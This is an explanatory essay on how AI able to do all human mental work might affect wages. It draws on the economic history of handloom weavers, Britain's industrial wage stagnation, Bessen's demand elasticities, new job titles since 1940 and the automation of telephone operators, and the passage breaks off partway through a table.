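# Obsoleting AI and the value of human mental work

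## What is obsoleting AI, and why is mental work paid at all?

Obsoleting AI is artificial intelligence that can do any work the human mind can do, without human help. If such AI existed and cost little enough to run, employers would no longer need people for their thinking. Nobody had built it by December 2026, though some of the richest companies in history were trying. Economists, computer scientists and writers on labour disagree about what it would do to wages, to the bargaining power of people who work for a living, and to the place of work in society. The argument is nearly as old as the electronic computer, and it depends heavily on why employers pay for thinking.

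The word "obsoleting" comes from the journalist Garrison Lovely, who complains in *Obsolete* (2026) that the industry's usual name for its goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), draws attention to what the technology might be, when people should care about what it might do. Lovely prefers "Obsoleting Machine", meaning a machine that "produces labor itself" instead of products or services. Earlier automation let owners replace some labour with capital, as when tractors replaced scythes, but only to a point, because somebody still had to drive the tractor. People take a long time to raise and educate, and each can only do so much work. An owner of Obsoleting Machines who wanted more labour would just buy another machine.

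This test is hard to pass because Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* (2026), an excerpt from the book, requires the machine to join a team indefinitely and do the job from end to end. Automating 99.9 percent of a process doesn't count. Driverless cars and customer-service bots still need a person to step in now and then, so they have not yet made people obsolete in driving or customer service. Even for a machine that passes, Lovely makes exceptions for jobs where customers want a human touch and jobs that the law protects.

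OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The difference between "most" and "all" matters a great deal for wages. AI that outperformed people at 60 percent of valuable work would meet this definition and leave people the other 40 percent, and pay for that 40 percent might well go up. OpenAI's chief executive seems to have something like this in mind. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects that people with easy access to AI "will find new ways to generate value", though he grants that governments may need new economic models if everyone is to take part.

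Economists mostly define full automation in terms of tasks rather than intelligence. In their models, production is a list of tasks, each a unit of work that an employer can give to a person or a machine. A job is a bundle of tasks. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, and full automation is the limit at which employers no longer prefer a person for any task. Because that preference depends partly on price, so does the economists' definition, whereas OpenAI's wording covers only performance.

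Lovely considers all human labour, including physical work. Obsoleting AI is a narrower idea that covers only mental work, meaning paid work whose value comes from thinking, such as analysis, writing, design, decisions and research. Whether the AI can also do physical work is a separate question. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), the mathematician Norbert Wiener compared a computer on its own to an isolated brain, and an automatic factory, with its instruments and motors, to a complete animal. An isolated brain could do all of an accountant's job but only part of a plumber's. It might work out from a description why a boiler had failed, but someone would still have to fix it.

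### Capability, cost and adoption

When people say that AI "can replace" a worker, they may mean that it can do the worker's tasks, that it does them for less than the worker costs, or that the firm has handed them over to it. Years can pass between these stages. A RAND Corporation paper, *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), already separated ability from cost, arguing that as programmers solve the technical problems, the choice between man and computer depends less on feasibility and more on the economic and other consequences.

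Wiener's example was a computer good enough to control a factory, which he thought would probably cost only a few thousand dollars once mass-produced. He could easily imagine car makers and wholesale grocers buying one, but not corner groceries or corner garages. Some businesses are too small to afford the machine, and in others the work varies so much that nearly every job would need a new program. Variety is less of an obstacle for today's language models, which don't need a new program for each job, but someone still has to reorganise the shop around them.

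The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) relies on this gap between ability and use in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers. He takes seriously the prospect of AI that improves itself, yet argues that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Slower change would give displaced workers more time, but his claim is about speed and leaves open where they would end up.

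By December 2026, AI could do some kinds of mental work better than nearly anyone, but it still could not do most office jobs by itself. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), by Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, collects evidence of AI's strengths. AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. The independent evaluator METR spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel calls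 it "totally wrong" to assume that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive.

Informed people disagree by a decade or more about when the rest will follow. Earlier in 2026, Patel put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away, but on November 13 he predicted that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later he hosted Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil still sees about a 20 percent chance that an explosion of progress will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts that chance above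 50 percent. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.

These dates are not all for the same event. Patel's 2030 date is for what AI will be able to do, while full automation plausibly also needs robots, cheap computing and willing firms. Patel and Erdil may therefore be ten years apart partly because they are predicting different things. Erdil expects AI in 2027 to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, which gives some idea of how far physical work lags behind mathematics. All these dates are conjecture from people who follow the field closely. Patel's own estimate moved by years within about three months, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any single date.

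### Why employers pay for thinking

People are paid for mental work because it is useful and scarce. In *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*, Katja Grace (2026) explains that it has been scarce because, until recently, it came almost entirely from human brains, which made it expensive to use and slow to scale up. Societies could raise more people, but more people also bring more problems that need thought. They could also give people better concepts and tools, but people still had to use them to do the thinking. Grace compares the situation to living off wild plants before farming. Everyone is born with one brain, and most people have to sell much of their thinking to live.

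AI would make mental work less scarce without making it less useful. This bears on pay because an employer will buy one more hour of somebody's time only if it brings in at least what it costs. Economists call the extra output from that hour its marginal product. In a competitive market, the wage settles close to it, because a firm that pays much less loses the worker to a rival and a firm that pays more loses money.

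A company's first hour of legal advice in a year may save it from ruin, while the thousandth may only tidy up a footnote. If any lawyer's hour will do for either job, the company won't pay more for one hour than for another, so the marginal hour, the least valuable one it still wants to buy, sets the price of them all. Mental work could therefore become more plentiful and do more good in total than ever before while hourly pay fell.

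### Ten tasks in a small office

A hypothetical tax office has five accountants who each work 40 hours a week. Each client's file takes ten one-hour tasks, so the office finishes 20 files a week, and clients pay $500 a file. If we ignore rent and all other expenses, one more hour of an accountant's time completes a tenth of a file and brings in $50. This $50 is the marginal product of an hour's work, and because other offices compete for the same staff, it is also the hourly wage.

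Now AI takes over four of the ten tasks: sorting the receipts, entering the figures, checking the sums and filling in the forms. It costs $20 a file and replaces work that used to cost $200. In these four tasks AI is a substitute for the accountants, since the office can use either one. In the other six, which include interviewing the client and judging doubtful deductions, AI is a complement to the accountants because each file now needs six hours of their work instead of ten, so they complete more files per hour.

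If the volume of business stays the same, the office needs 80 fewer hours of work a week, four for each of its 20 files. This fall in the demand for labour is the displacement effect. How pay for the other six tasks changes depends on how many extra files come in.

Suppose clients are waiting to pay $500 per file, and trained accountants are hard to find. The five accountants now finish 33 files a week. Each file takes six hours and brings in $480 after the $20 for the AI, so an hour of an accountant's time brings in $80. Rival offices bid wages up toward that figure.

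Suppose instead that the town has only 20 files a week, however low the price. Three accountants can do them all. The other two offer to work for less, down to what they could earn in another trade, say $30 an hour, and everyone's pay falls to that level. Competition between offices then cuts the price of a file to $200, so the gain goes to the clients.

The break-even point lies between these cases. At the old wage of $50, a file costs $320 to produce. If clients bring in 33 files a week at that price, the roughly 13 extra files use up the 80 hours that AI saved, and all five accountants keep their jobs at the same pay. The 36 percent price cut therefore has to bring in two thirds more business to leave jobs and pay unchanged. Pay rises if it brings in more than that, and if it brings in less, either pay falls or an accountant leaves.

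| | Files a week | Price of a file | Paid hours a week | Hourly pay | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | $500 | 200 | $50 | 100% |
| Clients queue at the old price | 33 | $500 | 200 | $80 | 96% |
| A lower price brings two thirds more files | 33 | $320 | 200 | $50 | 94% |
| No extra files at any price | 20 | $200 | 120 | $30 | 90% |

The productivity effect is the demand for labour that comes from cheaper production. Some of that demand is elsewhere in the economy. A client who saves $180 on a tax return will spend it on something, and that spending may pay for someone's work, though perhaps not an accountant's.

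The last column shows the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital and land. It falls in every case, including the one where pay rises by 60 percent, so a falling labour share does not by itself mean that workers are worse off. The size of the fall depends on what the AI's owner can charge. An owner with no competitors might charge $150 a file instead of $20. An accountant's hour would then be worth $58 instead of $80, even with clients queuing, and the labour share would drop to 70 percent.

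Pay also depends on which four tasks AI takes. If it takes the ones that need an accountant's training, and any careful clerk could do the remaining six for $25 an hour, clerks will come in from other trades. Pay for those six tasks will then fall toward $25 an hour, no matter how many clients there are.

Finally, the office might start selling a new service, such as monthly advice on cash flow. If people do this work better than machines, it fills hours that the displacement effect freed. Economists call this the new-task effect, or reinstatement. Obsoleting AI is a special case because it can do any mental work, including the new tasks. Even if customers want many new services, the office could give all of that work to the AI.

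### Wiener, Good and Simon

In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener described the first industrial revolution as the devaluation of the human arm. A labourer with a pick and shovel could not undercut a steam shovel at any wage a person could live on. Wiener thought the modern revolution would devalue the brain in the same way, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". Skilled scientists and administrators might survive it, as some skilled carpenters and dressmakers had survived the first, but the average person would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy". Wiener took the warning to the labour unions and got a sympathetic hearing from one or two senior people in the C.I.O., the American union federation, but nothing more came of it.

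In the revised edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener wrote that offices were in as much danger as factories, because the machine "plays no favorites between manual labor and white-collar labor". He considered the automatic machine the economic equivalent of a slave, and argued that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its conditions. He guessed that the new tools would take ten to twenty years to become established, and that the resulting unemployment would make the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke". The slump did not come, but Wiener was writing about machines that could make low-level judgments, which are far less capable than obsoleting AI, so the failed forecast is weak evidence about what obsoleting AI would do.

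I. J. Good, a British mathematician, took up the stronger case in 1965. Designing machines is itself mental work, so a machine that outdid people at all mental work would also be better at designing machines. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) summarizes the explosion Good envisioned: the smarter AI gets, the faster it can make itself smarter. People would not need to invent anything else, which is why people talk of a "last invention". This implies that the engineers' jobs, which look like a safe fallback for other workers, would become obsolete along with the rest.

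The hopeful reply came from Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research who was very confident that AI would succeed. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes his 1960 comparison of people and machines. People had lost their advantage as a source of power and in many simple, repetitive sequences of eye, brain and hand. They kept their greatest advantage in using the brain as a flexible, general-purpose problem-solver, in using their senses and hands flexibly, and in having legs to carry these abilities over rough ground.

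Simon was referring to comparative advantage, which belongs to whoever gives up least by doing a task. Langlois gives the example of a person who is better than a colleague at both management and secretarial work. It can still make sense to give the colleague all the secretarial work if the first person's lead is larger in management. The same reasoning applies if the better worker is a machine. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage* concludes from Simon's 1965 book that people and machines can both be fully employed, whatever their relative productivity. The principle guarantees that people will have something to do, but not that the work will pay enough to live on.

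Simon's inventory has held up less well than the principle. Obsoleting AI would remove the first item, and robots would threaten the other two. Langlois also argued that even if AI research had no limits, building machines as narrow specialists would still make economic sense. But the leading models of 2026 are general-purpose products, and companies have spent enormous sums to make them so.

The economist Robert Heilbroner, a contemporary of Simon's, disagreed with him. The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013) quotes Heilbroner's warning that technology now threatened the "sorting, filing, checking, calculating" skills of the office worker. When Heilbroner repeated the worry in a review of Simon's book, Simon replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1966. He agreed that machines had pushed workers out of agriculture and manufacturing, but said they had not pushed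 them out of the labour market. American unemployment was below 4 percent and falling after half a century of rapid technical change, which Simon took to show that "economic institutions, not technology" set the level of employment.

Simon was careful about how far ahead he applied this argument. Heilbroner had worried about 2046, when Simon projected that the average income would be $112,000. Simon said he was "preoccupied with my generation and my children's" and left 2046 to the philosophers. That year is six years after Erdil's median date for full automation.

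## When earlier machines replaced workers, did new work appear?

New work did appear, when measured across whole economies over several decades. Economic historians' figures on jobs support Simon's reply to Heilbroner. But in Britain, the first country to industrialise, real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) probably lagged behind output for decades, and some trades disappeared.

### The handloom weavers

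About 37,000 people in Britain wove cotton by hand in 1780, usually on looms in their own cottages. Spinning mills then flooded the market with cheap yarn that had to be woven, and by 1820 there were 240,000 handloom weavers. In *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2017) estimates that one in ten British men was weaving cotton in the early nineteenth century, and that weavers earned two or three times as much as a labourer in the trade's golden age. Automation at first made weavers prosperous because it replaced spinners and created more work for weavers.

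The handloom weavers' high pay also made them worth replacing. William Horrocks's power loom of 1802 averaged only 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, while a good handloom weaver averaged 65. But the mills ran for 12 to 14 hours a day and employed women at lower wages, and a new machine for preparing the thread let a weaver with an assistant run two looms instead of one. Allen calculates that a standard piece of cloth cost 300 pence to make by hand at golden-age wages, which Horrocks's loom could match at 33 passes a minute. If weavers had still earned only 70 percent of a building labourer's wage, as they did around 1770, the handmade piece would have cost 245 pence, and a power loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to compete. Looms did not reach that speed until around 1820.

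Allen had to reconstruct these costs, but events in Ulster support the argument. Linen weavers there still worked by hand in the 1840s. A cotton power loom needed only small changes to weave linen, but Irish labour was too cheap to be worth replacing. Manufacturers brought in power looms after deaths and emigration during the Famine had reduced the number of workers and wages had risen.

In Britain the change took about thirty years, as Allen's figures show:

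| Year | Cotton cloth woven by power | Power looms | Handloom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1812 | 1% | 2,400 | 208,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | 14,150 | 240,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |
| 1860 | 100% | 400,000 | 10,000 |

Hand weavers' pay fell long before their jobs disappeared. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Nicholas Crafts (2020) quotes figures showing that a weaver's weekly wage rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, then fell back to 75 pence by 1830. Yet in 1832 there were only 5 percent fewer weavers than at the peak, so anyone counting only jobs would have thought the trade fairly healthy. By mid-century, building labourers earned three to four times as much as the remaining hand weavers.

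### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels described the misery of English workers in 1845, and economists have argued ever since about how typical it was. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named the period after him and reports that between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46 percent while the average real wage rose by only 12 percent. The worst stretch was from 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63 percent a year and real wages did not grow at all. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 percent compared with 90 percent.

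Allen's explanation is that the new technology made capital scarce, because Britain needed mills, engines, railways and housing for the growing cities all at once. In Allen's model, capital is a poor substitute for labour, so when capital is scarce its owners take a larger share of output. The return on capital rose from about 10 percent a year in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent in the middle of the nineteenth. The owners saved and invested part of these profits, and eventually there was enough capital for wages to rise in line with productivity. Wages rose because more capital made each worker more valuable. Capital that can do the worker's job by itself may not have this effect.

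Factors besides technology also held wages down. The British population was growing unusually fast, and when Allen reran his model without that growth, the pause in wages disappeared. Crafts uses older data to estimate that before industrialisation, population growth as fast as that of 1770 to 1820 would have cut real wages by about 25 percent, so the small rise in those years was a fairly good result. Other historians blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Allen considers these incidental because his model reproduces the pause without them. That argument is not conclusive, because a model can fit the figures and still leave out a real cause.

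The figures themselves are also disputed. Crafts finds that Allen's method, correctly applied, gives a 39 percent rise in output per worker between 1780 and 1840, and that Allen's own cost-of-living index gives an 18 percent rise in real wages. This reduces the gap from 34 percentage points to 21. Humphries and Weisdorf put the rise in real wages at 35 percent, which would nearly close the gap, and Gregory Clark puts it at 46.5 percent, which would reverse it.

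Allen had already answered an earlier version of Clark's work. He argued that some of Clark's price data were better than the old data and some were worse, and that an index using the best of both was much closer to the old index. Even Clark's own index showed a pause. Crafts, who disagrees with Allen about much else, also sees no good reason to prefer either of the rival wage series. On balance, the pause in living standards looks real, though smaller than Allen's headline numbers suggest.

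Allen estimates that Britain's labour share fell from about 60 percent of national income in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth. Crafts objects that Allen adjusted wages for the prices of what workers bought, although the labour share depends on the prices of what Britain produced. These prices diverged because Britain exported a lot of cotton cloth, which was quickly getting cheaper. Between 1770 and 1840, wages rose 27 percent when adjusted for workers' cost of living and 40 percent when adjusted for the prices of British output, while output per worker rose 44 percent.

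By this calculation, the labour share rose only slightly, from 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860. Profits grew from 17 percent of national income in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860, but mostly at the expense of landlords, whose rents fell from 22 percent to 8.5 percent. Crafts's argument is stronger than Allen's. The annual price data needed for the calculation did not exist when Allen wrote, and Allen's own later estimates, which Crafts cites, put the labour share at 56.6 percent in both 1798 and 1846.

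Crafts thinks the real puzzle is why such famous inventions raised productivity so little at first. Steam power added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Wages could hardly have risen fast with so little extra output.

### The move out of farming

Farming employed 36 percent of British workers in 1801. Over the next few decades, farm families lost income to threshing machines and spinning mills. Threshing machines took away the winter work that many labourers had relied on, and the labourers responded with the Captain Swing riots of 1830–32. Spinning mills had already ended the cottage spinning that once employed most of the country's women. Allen argues that much of the poverty people blamed on farm labourers' large families came from the loss of their wives' earnings.

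Between the mid-nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the amount of corn, oats and wheat that a farm worker in the United States could produce grew by 2.3 to 2.6 percent a year, enough to multiply it by three and a half to four over 55 years. The share of Americans working on farms fell, while employment in textile mills and steelworks rose sharply.

Labour-saving machinery alone does not explain why farms shed workers before factories did. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), James Bessen, an economist at Boston University's law school, points out that output per worker grew faster in cotton and steel, at about 3 percent a year, than in grain. If machinery alone determined job losses, factories should have shed workers faster than farms.

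The usual explanation is that people can only eat so much. The statistician Ernst Engel found in 1857 that richer households spend a smaller share of their budgets on necessities. But clothing is also a necessity, and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold over the nineteenth century, while American cotton workers became nearly thirty times as productive. Leaving imports and exports aside, making that cloth took more than three times as much labour as before.

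### Why automation first added jobs and later cut them

The boom did not last. In 1958 the American industry that wove cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers, and primary steelmaking employed more than 500,000. By 2011 they employed 16,000 and 100,000. Productivity had been rising all along, so Bessen looked to changes in customer demand for an explanation.

The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose competition keeps the price of cloth equal to its labour cost. If productivity doubles and hourly wages stay the same, the price halves. Each yard now takes half as much labour, so the industry keeps all its workers only if it sells twice as much cloth.

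With a constant elasticity of 2, halving the price multiplies sales by 2², or four. Selling four times as much cloth with half the labour per yard takes twice as many workers. If the elasticity is 0.5, sales rise only by a factor of √2, about 1.41, and employment falls by about 29 percent (1.41 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.71). In general, multiplying productivity by *k* multiplies employment by *k* to the power (elasticity − 1). Employment rises when the elasticity is above 1, falls when it is below 1, and stays the same when it is 1.

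This formula leaves out the cost of the machine. The hypothetical tax office also had to pay for its AI, so it needed an elasticity of about 1.14, not 1, to keep everybody employed at the old wage. The more the machine's owner charges, the higher the elasticity needed to save the jobs.

Bessen estimates that the elasticity fell enormously in all three of the industries he studied:

| Industry | Early estimate | Late estimate |
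|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

This is because people have many uses for cloth and value some much more than others. Someone who owns one set of clothes will pay a lot for it. The same person might buy a second set, and then curtains, but only if cloth is cheap. When cloth is expensive, a price cut makes many of these uses affordable, and sales jump. Once most people have all the clothes and curtains they want, even a large price cut raises sales only slightly. American output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight hundredfold between 1810 and 2011, which was more than enough to reach that point.

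Bessen's model tracks the rise and fall of employment in these industries fairly well, though he calls the elasticities "very rough estimates". It overpredicts employment in steel after 1982 and in textiles after 1995, when foreign competition took some of the jobs. Three manufacturing industries are also a small sample for predicting demand for legal advice or medical care. Still, the basic arithmetic applies to any industry where people do part of the work and savings reach the customer.

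Where machines do all of the work, extra sales create no jobs for people. Such cases have been rare. Bessen checked what had happened by 2010 to the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census and found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance he could attribute largely to automation. Telegraph operators disappeared too, but because customers stopped sending telegrams. Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* (2019) adds that some industries may grow while others shrink, so even without mass unemployment, many workers may have to change both industry and occupation.

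### New kinds of work since 1940

Extra demand for old products explains only part of where the jobs came from. Some were in new occupations, such as wind turbine technician, a job nobody had in 1940. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) measured how much new work has appeared by using an index of about 35,000 job titles that the US Census Bureau keeps for its own staff. Americans describe their jobs to the census in their own words, and clerks look up each description in the index. When the clerks keep meeting a title that isn't there, managers decide whether it is common and distinct enough to add.

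Autor and colleagues compared editions of the index from 1930 to 2018 to see roughly when each title appeared. "Airplane designer" entered in 1950. The Wright brothers had given their occupation as "Inventor, aeroplane" four decades earlier, after calling themselves bicycle merchants in the 1900 census. "Artificial intelligence specialist" entered in 2000 and "Sommelier" in 2010. The researchers excluded rewordings of titles already in the index, such as "Software applications developer" for "Software developer".

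By one estimate, about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 held job titles added since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent in factory production jobs.

The 60 percent figure is approximate because the census does not record how many people hold each title. If a third of the titles within an occupation are new, the researchers assume that a third of its workers hold them. They could check this assumption against complete records from 1940, which preserve people's own descriptions of their work. Occupations with a larger share of new titles did have more workers in those titles, but the increase was less than proportional. A new title also isn't always a new activity. Sommeliers existed before 2010, but there were too few of them for the index to include the title. Much of the 60 percent is old work that has become specialised, as when an electrician learns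 to install solar panels, so the finding does not mean that 60 percent of today's work would have been unrecognisable in 1940.

New work began to benefit different people around 1980. In the four decades before then, new jobs were spread across occupations much as existing jobs were, and many were in middle-paid factory and clerical work. After 1980, fewer of the new jobs were middle-paid. For workers with college degrees, new professional jobs made up for the entire decline. For workers without degrees, most of the replacement jobs were in low-paid personal and health services, with a modest increase in professional jobs.

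Autor and colleagues also asked which inventions create new work. They compared the text of US patents from 1920 to 2018 with descriptions of occupations to distinguish two kinds of invention. Augmenting inventions improve or extend what an occupation produces, as a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails did for nail technicians. Automating inventions do tasks that workers had been doing, as a 1976 mail-processing machine did for mail handlers. Occupations with more augmenting inventions gained new job titles and employment, while automating inventions reduced employment and brought no new titles. To check that inventions were causing these changes, the researchers used breakthrough patents from two decades earlier to predict later ones, and found similar effects.

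This undermines one popular hopeful view, that automation itself creates the jobs that replace those it eliminates. In Autor and colleagues' data, new work came from other inventions and from growing demand. Where demand fell, as in occupations that lost business to Chinese imports, new work appeared more slowly. Inventions that automated work and inventions that created it often arrived in the same occupations at about the same time, which may be why people confuse their effects. Handloom weavers experienced both within a lifetime, as machine spinning expanded their trade and the power loom then destroyed it.

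### Whether new tasks have kept pace

Counting new job titles doesn't show whether new work made up for the work that machines took over, particularly because the Census Bureau rarely deletes obsolete titles. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) instead use industry data, including changes in the labour share and in the mix of occupations, to infer whether production has shifted toward tasks done by machines or by people.

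They find that American employment grew more slowly in the three decades after 1987 than in the postwar decades before it, and attribute this to all three effects in the tax-office example. The displacement effect sped up, especially in manufacturing, and the new-task effect weakened. Productivity also grew more slowly, so automation did less to make the country richer and raise spending on everything else. New tasks kept appearing after 1987, but they fell further behind the tasks that machines were taking over.

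The method is indirect, and the labour share can fall for reasons unrelated to tasks, such as firms gaining more power over prices. But the patent evidence points in a similar direction. Autor and colleagues find signs that automation has reduced demand for labour more since 1980 than it did before, while the boost to demand from inventions that augment workers has not grown to match. They warn that their measures are too imprecise to settle the matter.

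### Expert and inexpert tasks

None of this explains why automation raises pay in some occupations and lowers it in others. Computers took over many routine tasks from accounting clerks and from inventory clerks between 1980 and 2018. The results, in figures from Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, were nearly opposite:

| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Real hourly pay in 1980 | Real hourly pay in 2018 |
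|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks lost mostly the simpler part of their job, such as basic bookkeeping. They still solved problems and made decisions, which takes training. Inventory clerks lost the harder part, such as computing prices and checking stock against specifications, and kept the counting, weighing and shelving. Almost anybody can do those tasks, so more people could apply for the job and pay fell.

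Autor and Thompson's explanation assumes that employers can't easily split up the tasks in a job. Everyone in the occupation has to be able to do all of its remaining tasks, so the hardest one determines who can enter. If inexpert tasks are taken away, fewer people are qualified for the job that remains, and it pays more. Taking away expert tasks opens the job to more people at lower pay, as in the hypothetical tax office, where AI took over the tasks that needed an accountant's training and clerks came in at $25 an hour.

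To test the idea on 303 occupations, the researchers scored expertise using the words in official task descriptions rather than their own opinions of each job. They counted rare words that turn up mainly in one field, such as engineering or plumbing, as signs of expertise. They then compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks each occupation had lost, kept or gained. Relative to the rest of the economy, occupations that lost inexpert tasks tended to have rising pay and falling employment, while those that lost expert tasks tended to have falling pay and rising employment.

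The number of tasks matters as well as their difficulty. Occupations tended to grow when they gained tasks overall and shrink when they lost them. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have declined because businesses had all the bookkeeping they wanted, which is Bessen's explanation for textiles.

The rise in accounting clerks' pay is the difference between what the average clerk earned in 1980 and in 2018, when there were half a million fewer clerks. Someone who was good at entering figures and not much else may not have benefited from it.

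### Jobs, pay and time

By Crafts's estimate of 1.3 percent annual growth, the amount of labour used in Britain's economy more than doubled between 1800 and 1860. Some of the new work was better than the old. The share of families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 8.6 percent in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846. But the number of jobs can hold up even when workers are worse off, because people with no other income will usually take whatever work they can get. Handloom weavers, for example, kept working at a quarter of their old wage.

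Pay took much longer to improve. In the wage series that Crafts uses, average real earnings in 1830 were less than 5 percent above their level in 1800. Between 1830 and 1860 they rose by 35 percent, and by 1850 they had nearly caught up with the growth in output per worker since 1770. The American evidence since 1980 is less encouraging for people without a college degree, because much of the new work open to them has been in low-paid services.

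The machines also spread slowly. Steam contributed most to British productivity in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, nearly a hundred years after James Watt's patent. The power loom's share of cotton cloth took about three decades to rise from 5 percent to 95 percent. That was long enough for many weavers' children to learn a different trade, but it did little to help weavers who were already forty.

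## What became of the workers whose jobs were automated?

Most of these workers found other work, but it often paid less, and some older workers stopped working. Economy-wide totals don't show this, because a job counts the same whether a displaced worker or a school leaver takes it. Researchers have to follow the same individuals for years to see what happened to them.

### The telephone operators

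In 1920, most telephone calls in the United States required an operator to plug a wire into the right socket on a switchboard. AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the country's largest employer. Its operators were nearly all white, American-born women, and most were under 26. As many as 40 percent of them left each year, so roughly one in seven white women born in the United States around 1900 did the job at some point.

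Mechanical exchanges let callers connect themselves by turning a dial. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied how this affected the operators and the young women who came after them. The machines took about 60 years to spread through the whole network. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, they explain that this was because nearly everything else AT&T did was built around the operators, and because automatic switching made money only in larger markets.

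Within a town, however, the change was abrupt. After two or three years of preparation, engineers cut the wires to the switchboards and connected the machines in a few minutes. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. For those 14 years, young women in the two towns faced much the same economy, but only Lawrence had the machines.

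Feigenbaum and Gross made this kind of comparison for 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which switched by 1940. They took the switch dates from AT&T's archives and local newspapers, then used census records to compare changes in cities that had switched with changes over the same years in cities that had not. This method is reliable only if both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Larger cities tended to switch earlier, so the researchers allowed for different trends in cities of different sizes. They found that the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent immediately after a city switched.

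That figure is probably too high. Arora (2026), in *When Covariates Mask Pre-Trends*, points out that operator jobs were already growing faster in the cities that were about to switch. Feigenbaum and Gross had adjusted for each city's population in the same census year as the job count. But a growing city gains residents and operators together, so the adjustment hid much of the earlier difference in growth. Arora calculates an average fall of about 46 percent with the original adjustment and 36 percent with 1910 population and employment figures. Automation still clearly reduced operator jobs. Arora did not re-examine what happened to the women.

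### The operators in post

Historians can rarely follow women from one census to the next, because most changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross got around this with FamilySearch, a website where people build family trees and attach old records to them. A descendant might have linked a woman's records under her maiden and married names. The researchers could trace only about one operator in six this way, but that gave them about 27,000 to follow for ten years. They compared these operators with working women of similar age and family situation from the same neighbourhoods, and compared operators in towns that had switched with operators in towns that had not.

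Many telephone operators would have left the job within ten years anyway, but automation made operators 8 percentage points less likely to still be in it a decade later. Women over 25, who were more likely to have made a career of the job, lost the most and were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among operators of all ages who still had jobs, those from automated exchanges were 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. Their occupations paid about 5 percent less than those of operators whose towns had kept the switchboards.

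The true loss of pay may have been larger or smaller, because the census did not record wages until 1940 and Feigenbaum and Gross had to use the typical pay in each woman's occupation. Their data also show each woman only once every ten years, so they miss any unemployment in between. They cite a government survey of 78 displaced operators that gives some of the missing detail. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 worked elsewhere, in shops, offices and other businesses. Many had been unemployed for a time and now earned less.

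### The women who came later

Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. In the cities that automated, the lost operator jobs equaled 0.66 percent of the number of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, yet the share of this group in work rose by an estimated 0.03 percentage points. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of 0.9, so the estimate does not quite rule out a fall in employment as large as the number of operator jobs lost.

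Among those who were working, the mix of jobs changed as follows:

| Change in share of working women, in percentage points | Aged 16–20 | Aged 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typists and secretaries | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 |

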